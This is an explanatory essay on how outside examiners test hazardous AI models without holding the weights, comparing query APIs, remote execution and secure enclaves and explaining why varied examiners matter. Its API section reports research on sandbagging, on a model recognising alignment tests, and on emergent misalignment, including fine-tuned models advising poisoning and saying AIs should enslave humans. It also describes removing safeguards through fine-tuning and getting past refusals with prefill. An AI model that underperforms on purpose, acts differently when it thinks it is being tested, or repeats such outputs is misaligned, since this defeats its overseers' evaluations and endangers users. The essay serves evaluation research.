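# Remote and enclave-based access to hazardous AI models: what outside examiners can and cannot do without the weights

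## Why examine a model without having a copy of it?

In remote examination, people study or test an AI model without ever holding a copy of it. The developer (the company or public body that trained the model) keeps the files, and the examiner works through an interface controlled by the developer or a third party. Examiners may be academics, auditors, government testers or volunteers. The practice matters most for hazardous models, whose unrestricted use could help someone cause grave harm, such as a cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon. A developer that hands out copies of such a model can't regain control over it, but if it keeps the model entirely private, it is the only judge of its own product.

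### Weights and release

A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the weights has the product of that spending and can run and alter the model without limit. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, while a closed model stays on computers under its developer's control. An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data.

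A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can take a file down, which deters casual users, but determined users can still find stored or reposted copies. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone install it.

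People can remove the safeguards from a released copy for much the same reason. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and a person running the model privately can leave them out. Others are in the weights, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of chosen examples, can undo this. A key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites experiments in which fewer than 100 examples defeated even techniques designed to resist such tampering.

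Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better than adding defences after training, because the model never learns the material. Bengio and colleagues report that it can be ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. Results so far are uneven, and Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. They think the realistic aim is to make the work onerous. A developer considering publishing a model's weights therefore has to judge how the model would behave without its safeguards. OpenAI tested this before releasing its gpt-oss models by fine-tuning them for harmful purposes, and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability.

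### When only the developer can look

The GPT-4o episode also points to the opposite problem, since people outside OpenAI found the fault. When a developer keeps its weights private and publishes its own test results, readers cannot see how its staff ran the tests or whether the company softened or withheld an unwelcome finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares this to companies "checking their own homework", which has a mixed record in other industries. Published results can also mislead without being false. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions developers who report only results obtained with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypassed them.

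Publishing everything would not help either. Many of the relevant details are confidential for good reasons, and only an expert can interpret them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes, without resolving the dilemma, that releasing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, while withholding the weights of others might hold back open science or concentrate a great deal of power.

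### Structured access

Structured access, the proposed middle way, lets people use or study a model through a controlled interface instead of giving them a copy. The term comes from Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford, whose *Structured Access* (2022) starts from the observation that a model is both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which they can use without seeing the file.

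Shevlane argued that holding back part of the information does not separate good uses from bad ones. Microsoft researchers had tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users could not generate replies unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the model's full capability. An interface allows finer distinctions, because the developer can vet users, forbid certain purposes, watch for abuse and withdraw a capability that turns out badly. These "use controls" work only if users cannot bypass them by altering or rebuilding the model, so the developer also needs controls on modification and reproduction. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an interface, partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared mass-produced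 disinformation.

Research was part of the idea from the start. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane suggested that researchers might submit code to run on a private model and receive only the results, much as some analysts work with health records. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, then reviewed the literature and interviewed AI researchers about what they needed. They found that lack of access frequently limited researchers' work and that the kind of access needed varied greatly between research areas, so a single interface is unlikely to serve everyone.

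Shevlane also considered the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands, and answered that developers could pass decisions about access to a neutral body, or that governments could regulate them. Four years later, this has mostly not happened. Brundage and colleagues find that when developers share non-public information, they usually do so under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

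### Three arrangements and one examiner's question

Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a model is withholding knowledge about a dangerous subject, such as how to grow a particular pathogen. The examiner asks about it, and the model gives a vague and partly wrong answer. The examiner cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model lacks the knowledge, its safety training steers it away from the topic, or it is sandbagging (performing below its capability on a test).

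A **query API** is an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs. The examiner can use it to ask the question in many ways, such as in another language, in harmless-looking steps, or inside a piece of fiction. Some hosts also show the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which may contain signs of deliberate underperformance. A host may even offer a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. If that version answers just as badly, refusal training is probably not the cause. One accurate answer would show that the model has the knowledge, but a thousand poor ones would be much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) stress in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries can reveal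 a failure but cannot, without further assumptions, rule one out.

With **remote execution**, the examiner sends code, the host runs it on the model, and only chosen results come back. The code can record the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. The examiner might feed in true and false statements about the pathogen and train a probe, a small classifier, to tell them apart using only the activations. If the probe succeeds where the model's own answers fail, the examiner has reason to suspect hidden knowledge, though methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect and a probe can mislead. The code might also fine-tune the model on a few related examples and check whether its answers improve. The host can set an egress limit, a cap or filter on what data may leave. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents a system that gives this kind of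 access to model internals, but for open-weight models, whose weights don't need to be kept secret.

A **secure enclave** is a hardware-protected computing space whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read. The developer loads the weights, the examiner loads the test questions, and both agree beforehand on the software that will run the test. The hardware then signs a report stating which software the enclave is running, which is called attestation, and only the agreed result comes out, perhaps a single score. If the examiner never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions, the test is a double-blind evaluation. This secrecy is useful for the pathogen question because a developer who knows the test items can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw, and because a list of expert questions about a pathogen may itself need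 to be kept out of circulation. However, the enclave does not make the answers easier to interpret. If the agreed software only submits questions and marks replies, a low score leaves the examiner with the same doubt as before. Charnock and colleagues also note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that such privacy-preserving tools must become more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale.

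### Depth of access

The depth of an examiner's access is separate from the arrangement that provides it, and is usually described in terms from software testing. With black-box access, the examiner sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or a selection of its activations. White-box access covers all internals, including the weights. Casper and colleagues (2024) add "de facto white-box" access, which lets the examiner run any process on the model but not copy the weights. The most permissive form of remote execution would amount to this.

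The boundaries between levels of access are not quite settled. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the examiner's own data as grey-box access, but Casper and colleagues place it beyond grey-box. Two audits with the same label may therefore have allowed quite different methods, so an audit result is hard to interpret unless the auditors state exactly what they could do.

Some of the most useful evidence lies outside the model. Casper and colleagues define "outside-the-box" access to include the training data, source code, documentation and internal test results, as well as technical help from the developer's staff. An examiner who learns that the training data included many papers on a pathogen has reason to distrust the model's vague answers about it, even before running any tests. Charnock and colleagues treat such information as a separate dimension, alongside access to the model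 and the time allowed for the work.

The name of an access arrangement does not reliably indicate the depth of access it provides. An enclave may permit only questions and answers, while an ordinary API may allow much more, as when OpenAI let outside users fine-tune GPT-3.5 through one. A remote-execution service with a strict egress limit might return less than either. Some developers have disputed that depth matters much. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input-output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim was also about source code, which reveals far less about what a neural network has learned than its weights and activations do.

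### Late 2026

The strongest models are closed, and open-weight models follow some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared publicly available models on a common index on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The real gap may be larger, because developers may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the typical gap at about four months.

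The lag is similar for cyberattack skills, which bear more directly on hazard. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for these skills, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag near the top of the four-to-seven-month range for a later model. An examiner who needs only the capabilities of half a year ago can therefore download a model and study its internals for as long as they like. But new capabilities appear first in closed models, such as the two in which AISI saw large jumps in cyber skill in April 2026. Until open-weight models catch up, examiners can study those capabilities only through the developer.

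Charnock and colleagues, who have proposed tiers of access for the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, report that outside evaluators are often limited to black-box access and have days rather than weeks for their work. The code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Some recent evaluations have allowed more time and a view of the chain of thought. But companies often have no legal duty to undergo outside assessment, so they can reduce the access they voluntarily grant.

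Anyone who plans to rely on controlled access therefore needs to know which kinds of examination are still possible without a copy of the weights. They also need to know who the examiners are, and which differences among them in method, research question, institution, funding and country disappear when everyone must use the same few access channels.

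## Why does it matter that examiners differ from one another?

A team that tests a model for two hundred hours brings one set of habits and may miss the same flaws throughout because of them. Ten teams with twenty hours each may go less deep, but they are less likely to overlook the same things. A common argument for letting in many different examiners is the hope of avoiding shared blind spots, which are flaws that a whole group misses for the same reason. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) write in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that independent reviewers add variety of method to a developer's own tests and uncover its blind spots, but they do not measure the effect. Philosophers of science have given reasons to expect it, and software companies have years of data on the similar practice of paying outsiders to find security flaws.

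### Arguments from the philosophy of science

Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions. In one of her examples, anthropologists who assumed that men's hunting drove human evolution took early humans' chipped stones for hunting tools, while those who gave women's gathering the leading role took the same stones for tools to dig up and prepare plants. Examiners can disagree in a similar way over a model's vague answer about a pathogen. An examiner who assumes that models always answer as well as they can will conclude that the model lacks the knowledge, while one who suspects sandbagging will see a reason to look further.

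Researchers who share an assumption rarely notice it, so Longino thought that a scientific community needs critics who do not share it. She also set four conditions for their criticism to work: public venues for it, standards that both sides accept, a community that changes its views in response, and equal intellectual authority among qualified participants. An examiner who can publish only with the developer's permission has no such venue, however unusual their outlook.

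Philip Kitcher reached a similar conclusion without relying on scientists having different assumptions. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), he imagined a community that can pursue a problem by two methods and agrees on which is more promising. If every scientist picks that method, the last few to join barely raise its chance of success and would have done more for the neglected one. Kitcher thought ambition might partly correct this, because a scientist who wants credit has a better chance of being the one who succeeds where there are fewer rivals. Among examiners of AI models, writing prompts is the easy and crowded method. The hundredth person to try it probably adds less than the first person to study the model's activations, but ambitious examiners can study activations only if someone gives them access.

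A community can also agree too soon. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that they can judge only by trying it. Each scientist uses whichever method looks better, based on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. When everyone hears from everyone, a few unlucky early trials can lead the whole community to drop the new method, and then nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake. Simulated communities with fewer links between scientists took longer to settle on a method but chose the better one more often.

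Zollman later cited research on stomach ulcers as a real example. A 1954 study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Warren and Marshall revived it in the 1980s. Similarly, if a prominent early test of a hazardous model found no dangerous ability, later examiners might look elsewhere. However, the simulation is not strong evidence that examiners should talk to each other less. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that sparse communication helps only under a narrow range of conditions, mainly when the problem is hard.

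### Do diverse groups beat able ones?

The best-known formal argument for variety makes a stronger claim and has attracted much more criticism. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated a search for high values on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each simulated solver has three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checks the points at those distances ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps leads to one. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one got stuck, and the group stops when all its members are stuck at the same point.

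Step lengths between 1 and 12 give 1,320 possible solvers. Hong and Page ranked them by individual performance and compared the ten best with ten picked at random. Over 50 trials, the best group averaged 92.56 and the random group 94.53. The best solvers lost because they resembled one another, and solvers that take the same steps tend to get stuck in the same places. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of nine in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). The random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs, and on one circle all nine of the best solvers used the step lengths 4 and 12.

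Hong and Page also offered a theorem. It assumes that no solver always finds the best answer, that for any lesser answer, some solver can improve on it, and that one solver is better on average than all the others. Under these conditions, they argued, a large enough random group will beat a group of the same size chosen as the best individuals from a much larger random draw.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised both parts of the argument in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She showed that the theorem needs a further assumption, that no two answers have the same value, and argued that with this correction it is trivial. Her example has six solvers, one for each face of a die, and selects them by throwing it. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick every solver at least once, and a group containing every solver can always reach the best answer. Ten thousand throws will pick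 the best solver far more than fifty times, so the "fifty best" are fifty copies of that solver, which by assumption do no better than one. The theorem therefore compares all the solvers with a single solver, and has no bearing on whom an employer should hire from a list of real applicants.

Thompson objected that the winning group in the simulation succeeded because of randomness. Random choices improve many algorithms, and when she built groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median random group. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called her criticisms of the theorem incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but thought her point about randomness was valuable. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, disputed that point too and attributed her result to an unclear measure of diversity. Hong and Page's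 measure compares step lengths position by position, so it treats a solver with steps 1, 2, 3 and one with steps 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although they try the same three steps. Grim and colleagues built groups whose members together covered as many step lengths as possible, and these clearly beat the random groups. This is good evidence that, at least in the simulation, a group benefits from the range of things its members try.

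Whether a group's range matters more than its members' ability depends on the problem. On Hong and Page's circle, neighbouring points have unrelated values, so a solver that does well on one circle was lucky and may do badly on the next. Grim and colleagues made the landscape smoother by assigning random values to only some points and connecting them with straight slopes. Once those points were more than about four steps apart on average, groups of the best individuals did slightly better than randomly chosen groups (0.760 against 0.756 at a spacing of six). Skill also began to carry over from one landscape to another, as people expect of expertise. But when the researchers allowed a much wider choice of step lengths, the randomly chosen groups did better again.

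Other critics doubt that such models can settle anything. *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) lists ten assumptions behind the theorem, including an unlimited supply of copies of each solver, and proves a rival theorem in which ability outperforms diversity under assumptions Romaniega considers more realistic. He still regards diversity as one important factor among others. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (Reijula and Kuorikoski, 2022) reports a replication and concludes that diversity may sometimes outperform ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when.

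The theorem is therefore a poor basis for choosing examiners at random. It is still true that a group gets stuck only where every member is stuck, so a new member who works just like the others adds little. How much weight to give an AI examiner's record depends largely on how far skill carries over from one model to the next. Picking people with good records makes sense when new models fail in familiar ways, but when they fail in new ways, records are a weaker guide and a range of approaches is more valuable.

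### Five kinds of variety

Examiners can differ in one way and be alike in all others, so it helps to separate several kinds of variety. The most obvious is method, such as prompting, probing and fine-tuning. If everyone in a group only writes prompts, they all share the limits of prompting, however many of them there are.

Examiners also differ in their questions and values, and so in what they count as a flaw. A team testing whether GPT-4o helps with weapons can do excellent work and never notice that the model flatters its users. Longino's argument applies most directly here, because people seldom test for something they do not regard as harmful.

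Examiners' institutions and funding affect what they can report without harming their own interests. A contractor may want another contract, an academic needs results that a journal will publish, and a government tester answers to officials with their own priorities. Two examiners who use quite different methods may both soften the same finding if the developer pays them.

Where examiners live and which languages they speak matter because a model may refuse a request in English but grant it in another language, and because people who live in a country are more likely to know which falsehoods or frauds would do harm there. But examiners from three continents may still approach problems the same way if they learned the same techniques from the same textbook. Hong and Page distinguish identity diversity, meaning differences in background, culture or training, from functional diversity, meaning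 differences in how people represent and solve problems. Their result concerns only functional diversity.

The least visible kind of variety is in infrastructure, meaning the software, hardware and interfaces that examiners use. If an interface silently cuts off long answers or rounds the activations it returns, everyone who relies on it gets the same error, whatever their method or country. Examiners can also share errors when many of them use the same AI model to write test questions or mark answers.

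Increasing one kind of variety among examiners can reduce another. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) argues that closed models deprive the largest systems of diverse perspectives, and proposes NNsight as a standard interface for remote execution. Such a standard would let small groups study very large models that they cannot run themselves, which should increase the variety of institutions and questions. But these groups would all depend on the same software. Bau envisages several hosts, including neutral third parties, which would reduce dependence on any one host but not on the common interface.

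### Headcount and independence

A long list of examiners may contain few independent judgements, and a simple formula gives an idea of how few. Suppose n examiners each estimate the chance that a model would help a novice complete a dangerous laboratory task, and a regulator averages their estimates. If their errors are equally large on average and unrelated, many of them cancel out, and the variance of the average (a measure of its scatter) is 1/n of the variance of a single estimate. If each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is larger, at (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of a single estimate's. This equals the variance that a smaller number of fully independent examiners would achieve:

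effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In a hypothetical example, 50 examiners whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 count as about 4.6 independent ones, and adding more examiners can never raise that number above 5. Ten examiners with a correlation of 0.05 count as 6.9, more than any number of examiners can reach at 0.2. At a correlation of 1, 50 examiners count as one, like the fifty copies in Thompson's example. The formula covers only scatter around the true value. If all the examiners underestimate a danger by the same amount because they share a faulty assumption, their average will be too low by that amount.

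Much of an examiner's work is searching for flaws rather than estimating a quantity, and a search has different arithmetic, since one success is enough. Suppose an interface can reveal only a share v of a model's flaws, and each examiner independently has a chance p of finding any given visible flaw. The chance that all n examiners miss a visible flaw is (1 − p)^n, so the share of all flaws that the group can expect to find is:

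expected detection = v(1 − (1 − p)^n)

In an invented case, the interface lets examiners detect 60% of the flaws (v = 0.6), and each examiner independently has a 20% chance of finding any one of those (p = 0.2). Ten examiners then find 54% of all the flaws, and a hundred find 60%. Adding more or better examiners cannot raise that figure, because the interface hides the other flaws from all of them. If better access raises v to 0.8, ten examiners find 71%.

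A second interface can help even if it is no better than the first. Suppose two interfaces each reveal 60% of the flaws, with 40% visible through both and therefore 80% visible through at least one. Ten examiners split evenly between the interfaces would together find about 63% of the flaws, compared with 54% if all ten used the same one.

These results depend heavily on p. If the flaws are hard to find and p is only 0.01, ten examiners find 6% of them through the original interface. Raising v to 0.8 increases this only to 8%, while using a hundred examiners with the original interface increases it to 38%. Better access therefore helps more with flaws that a competent examiner can find fairly easily once they are visible, while adding examiners helps more with obscure ones. Any real model is likely to have both kinds.

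### Evidence from bug bounties

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report security flaws in its software. Bounty records show who found what, so researchers can use them to check some of the claims about varied examiners. The comparison with AI models is imperfect. Engineers can usually reproduce and repair a software bug, but a model may misbehave only once in a thousand attempts, and further training may hide the behaviour without removing its cause.

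Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for many companies. The number of bugs found rose slightly faster than the number of researchers (with an exponent of 1.10), so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many bugs found. But each researcher found only a limited number in any one programme. The frequency of further finds fell steeply within a single programme and much more slowly across all of them, so researchers did better by moving to another programme.

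Maillart and colleagues explain this with an older theory that each tester brings a particular mix of skills and outlook, which exposes certain bugs and then few others. They advise companies to focus on recruiting newcomers rather than keeping researchers who have already done well. Their data fit this explanation but do not prove it. The records omit the hours that researchers worked, so some may have stopped because they were bored or underpaid. The exponent of 1.10 comes from comparing different programmes, and a company with buggier software may both attract more researchers and yield more bugs, so the exponent does not predict what a company's next hundred recruits would find.

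Security reports for two web browsers give more direct evidence that outsiders find different flaws from insiders. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, analysed 25,358 valid reports for Chromium, the basis of Google Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox. For both browsers, internal and external reports differed significantly in the type of weakness, the part of the browser, the programming language and the severity. Google's own staff and tools most often reported errors at the boundaries of memory buffers, while outsiders most often reported the use of memory after the program had released it.

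In the versions that ordinary users run, a second person independently reported only about 9% of the flaws in each browser. That figure understates how many a second person could have found, because developers fixed most flaws quickly. Even so, rediscoveries clustered in the first days after a report and then trailed off slowly, which suggests that a limited number of flaws are easy to find and many others can stay hidden for a long time.

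Atefi and colleagues also found a possible shared blind spot. Attackers exploited Firefox's XPConnect component more often than any other, but it appeared relatively rarely in outsiders' reports. Critical flaws made up 62.5% of those that attackers exploited but only 25.8% of those that outsiders reported. The researchers could identify only 18 exploited flaws in Firefox, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that even a large crowd of volunteers can pay too little attention to the flaws that attackers exploit.

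More recent data from Google qualify the advice to recruit newcomers. In July 2024 the company raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the reports from before and after the change, and found that exceptionally good ones rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Veterans turned their attention to more valuable bugs and a small group of very productive newcomers joined, though the total number of newcomers did not rise noticeably. The researchers could not tell whether these newcomers were more skilled than earlier ones or worked harder for the higher pay. In either case, a few people supplied much of the benefit, which a count of new recruits would not have shown.

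### The cost of noise and false alarms

Adding an examiner who differs from the others but is less competent can make a group's judgement worse. Suppose ten equally good examiners make independent errors and a regulator takes a plain average of their estimates. An eleventh examiner with independent errors improves that average only if their typical error is less than about 1.4 times as large as the others'. If the first ten examiners' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the limit rises to about 2.4 times, because an independent estimate helps more when the others tend to err in the same direction. The regulator could give weaker examiners less weight, but would first need a way to identify them.

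In a search, an incompetent examiner reports flaws that do not exist, and somebody has to check them, though other examiners' discoveries still stand. Most reports to Google's programmes do not lead to a bug in any product, even though people file them hoping to be paid. Wang and colleagues note that the spread of AI tools for writing bug reports in 2025 brought a flood of worthless ones, which sometimes raised reviewers' workload to a critical level. False alarms about a hazardous model could take longer to dismiss, because checking an alleged recipe for a pathogen takes a specialist. This work would also leave specialists less time to examine the model themselves.

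## What can examiners learn through a query API?

A query API is the simplest of the three arrangements. A person could ask a model the same questions in a chat window, but a program using the API can ask ten thousand overnight and record every answer. Hosts can add functions to the API, and each one lets examiners answer more kinds of questions about the model.

### What each extra makes possible

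A language model's output is partly random, so one answer reveals little about how the model usually behaves. An examiner can estimate how often a behaviour occurs by sending the same prompt many times, but rare behaviours require many samples. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts on average, the chance that n samples all miss it is 0.999^n, so the examiner needs about 3,000 samples to bring that chance down to 5%.

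Token probabilities (a token is a word or part of a word) can shorten this work. Suppose a model answers "No" each time an examiner asks whether it can complete a task. If the host returns the probabilities, the examiner may see from a single request that "Yes" had a 0.1% chance. Some hosts also let users set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is.

The system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message. An examiner who controls it can test the same model as a bank's assistant or as an unmonitored coding agent. With prefill, the examiner writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there, according to Anthropic's documentation. The model is less likely to refuse if its answer already begins with "Step one".

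Reasoning text can change how an examiner interprets a result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a sandbagging test that Apollo Research ran on GPT-5.5. Apollo gave the model reason to think that high scores might block its deployment or cause some of its abilities to be removed. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test. No samples in the comparison condition showed such signs. An examiner who saw only the answers would have had no reason to wonder whether the model would behave as well outside a test.

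For fine-tuning, the examiner uploads examples, the host trains a separate version of the model on them, and the examiner queries that version without receiving its weights. This can show whether a little training brings out an ability that prompting missed, or how training on one subject affects behaviour on others. Querying a helpful-only version, as in the pathogen example, helps rule out refusal training as the cause of a poor answer. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary (2025), the EU's code of practice gives token-level scores, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures as examples of adequate access for outside evaluators.

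### The research API proposed in 2023

Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers published since 2020. Researchers studied their own organisation's models in 32 of the papers, used open models in 22, and relied on an API alone in only six. None of the 19 papers on alignment (making models behave as people intend) relied on an API, probably because almost three quarters of them involved fine-tuning. The sample probably overstates the share of research done in-house, because it consisted of publications from five AI organisations and papers that cited them.

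In interviews with 12 researchers, seven (all academics) said that access often decided which projects they took on. Eight complained that they knew too little about the models they were querying. In one published case, a writer attributed a model's odd behaviour to its training on human feedback, then learned that the model had never had such training. Several interviewees still thought that querying alone was enough for much useful evaluation.

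Bucknall and Trager proposed that developers build "research APIs" with five features:

- information about which model is answering, how large it is and how the developer trained it
- token probabilities and a choice of sampling methods
- continued access to old versions, so that others can repeat an experiment
- fine-tuning, with an account of how the host carries it out
- families of models that differ in one respect only, such as size

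The proposal would give trusted researchers the more sensitive functions. It left out any way to inspect or alter a model's internals, because information about them was sensitive and the methods that used it were immature.

### What developers offer in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both subsidise outside researchers, but only for ordinary access. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* offers up to $1,000 of credit for its public models. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* also offers safety researchers up to $1,000 for its standard models, and reserves unreleased ones for a very small number of testing partners. In a much larger scheme, OpenAI will give 100,000 academics one year of something close to its $200-a-month ChatGPT subscription. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), the scheme is meant to help them use ChatGPT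 in their own fields. It therefore does little for people who want to study the model itself.

The developers have moved away from the 2023 proposal on fine-tuning. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027. Anthropic offers no fine-tuning through its own API and refers researchers to a preview on Amazon's cloud service. Examiners also have less control over sampling than before. Requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can fail if they set the temperature or use prefill, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but many research projects take longer than six months.

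Reasoning text is also harder to get. Anthropic encrypts it, and by default Haiku 5.5 returns none of it in readable form, though users can ask for a summary. AWS's *Request and Response* lists a test feature that shows the raw reasoning of some Claude models, but customers have to ask their account team for it. An examiner might also want to rerun a long conversation with one early message changed, to see whether the model's later behaviour depended on that message. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API for Claude Fable 5.2 rejects the changed conversation unless the examiner removes the reasoning that came after the change, and the model then answers without that reasoning. Anthropic says the aim is to stop people from extracting the reasoning to train rival models.

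A few organisations get more access. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given reasoning text to Apollo and to METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Most of what the 2023 proposal asked for is therefore available to at least some examiners, but an uninvited researcher can use less of it than the proposal envisaged.

### Emergent misalignment

Truthful AI, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, made the best-known discovery by outsiders using a fine-tuning API. The discovery grew out of research by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues on whether models can describe their own tendencies, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The researchers had fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50, and found that the models then described themselves as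 risk-seeking, although the examples never mentioned risk.

The researchers next fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, each pairing a programming request with an answer that contained an unflagged security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. When asked to rate itself, it gave the security of its code 15 out of 100 and its own alignment 40. The alignment rating made the researchers suspicious, so they asked for a napalm recipe, which the model refused to give. But when they asked harmless questions, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans and advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins containing antifreeze.

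The fine-tuned model gave clearly misaligned answers to a selected set of questions 20% of the time, and to a larger set 5.9% of the time. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. In their controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same kind of insecure code when the user asked for it for educational purposes. The flawed code alone therefore cannot explain the change. The context in which the model supplied it also seems to matter.

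Prompting the original model would not have revealed any of this, because the finding concerns what further training does to it. The researchers had to train GPT-4o, but could do so without its weights. The procedure was simple enough for others to copy, and *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* reports repeating it through OpenAI's API with one pass over the data and default settings. Truthful AI also found the effect in open models, so the API was not the only possible route. But the smaller GPT-4o mini did not show the effect unless the researchers asked for code, so a group limited to small models might easily have missed it.

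Another interpretation, proposed in the replication, is that fine-tuning merely broke the controls that developers add to a model after its first training, exposing the nasty answers underneath. OpenAI's own staff could test part of this idea. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports their experiment with a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. This version showed no general misalignment before fine-tuning, and after fine-tuning on bad advice it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. Losing the tendency to refuse therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But the helpful-only model had still been through other training after the first stage, so the experiment does not rule out that fine-tuning broke other controls.

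Wang and colleagues also examined GPT-4o's internal activations, which no outsider could do. They broke the activations down into 2.1 million features and compared them before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they associated with toxic characters, had a particularly strong influence. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They also reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

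Outsiders then found a weakness in that kind of remedy, again through the API. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the insecure-code training. In a related experiment, they mixed the two kinds of data. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt told it to write them inside Python code. For GPT-4.1, the figure was 31.2%.

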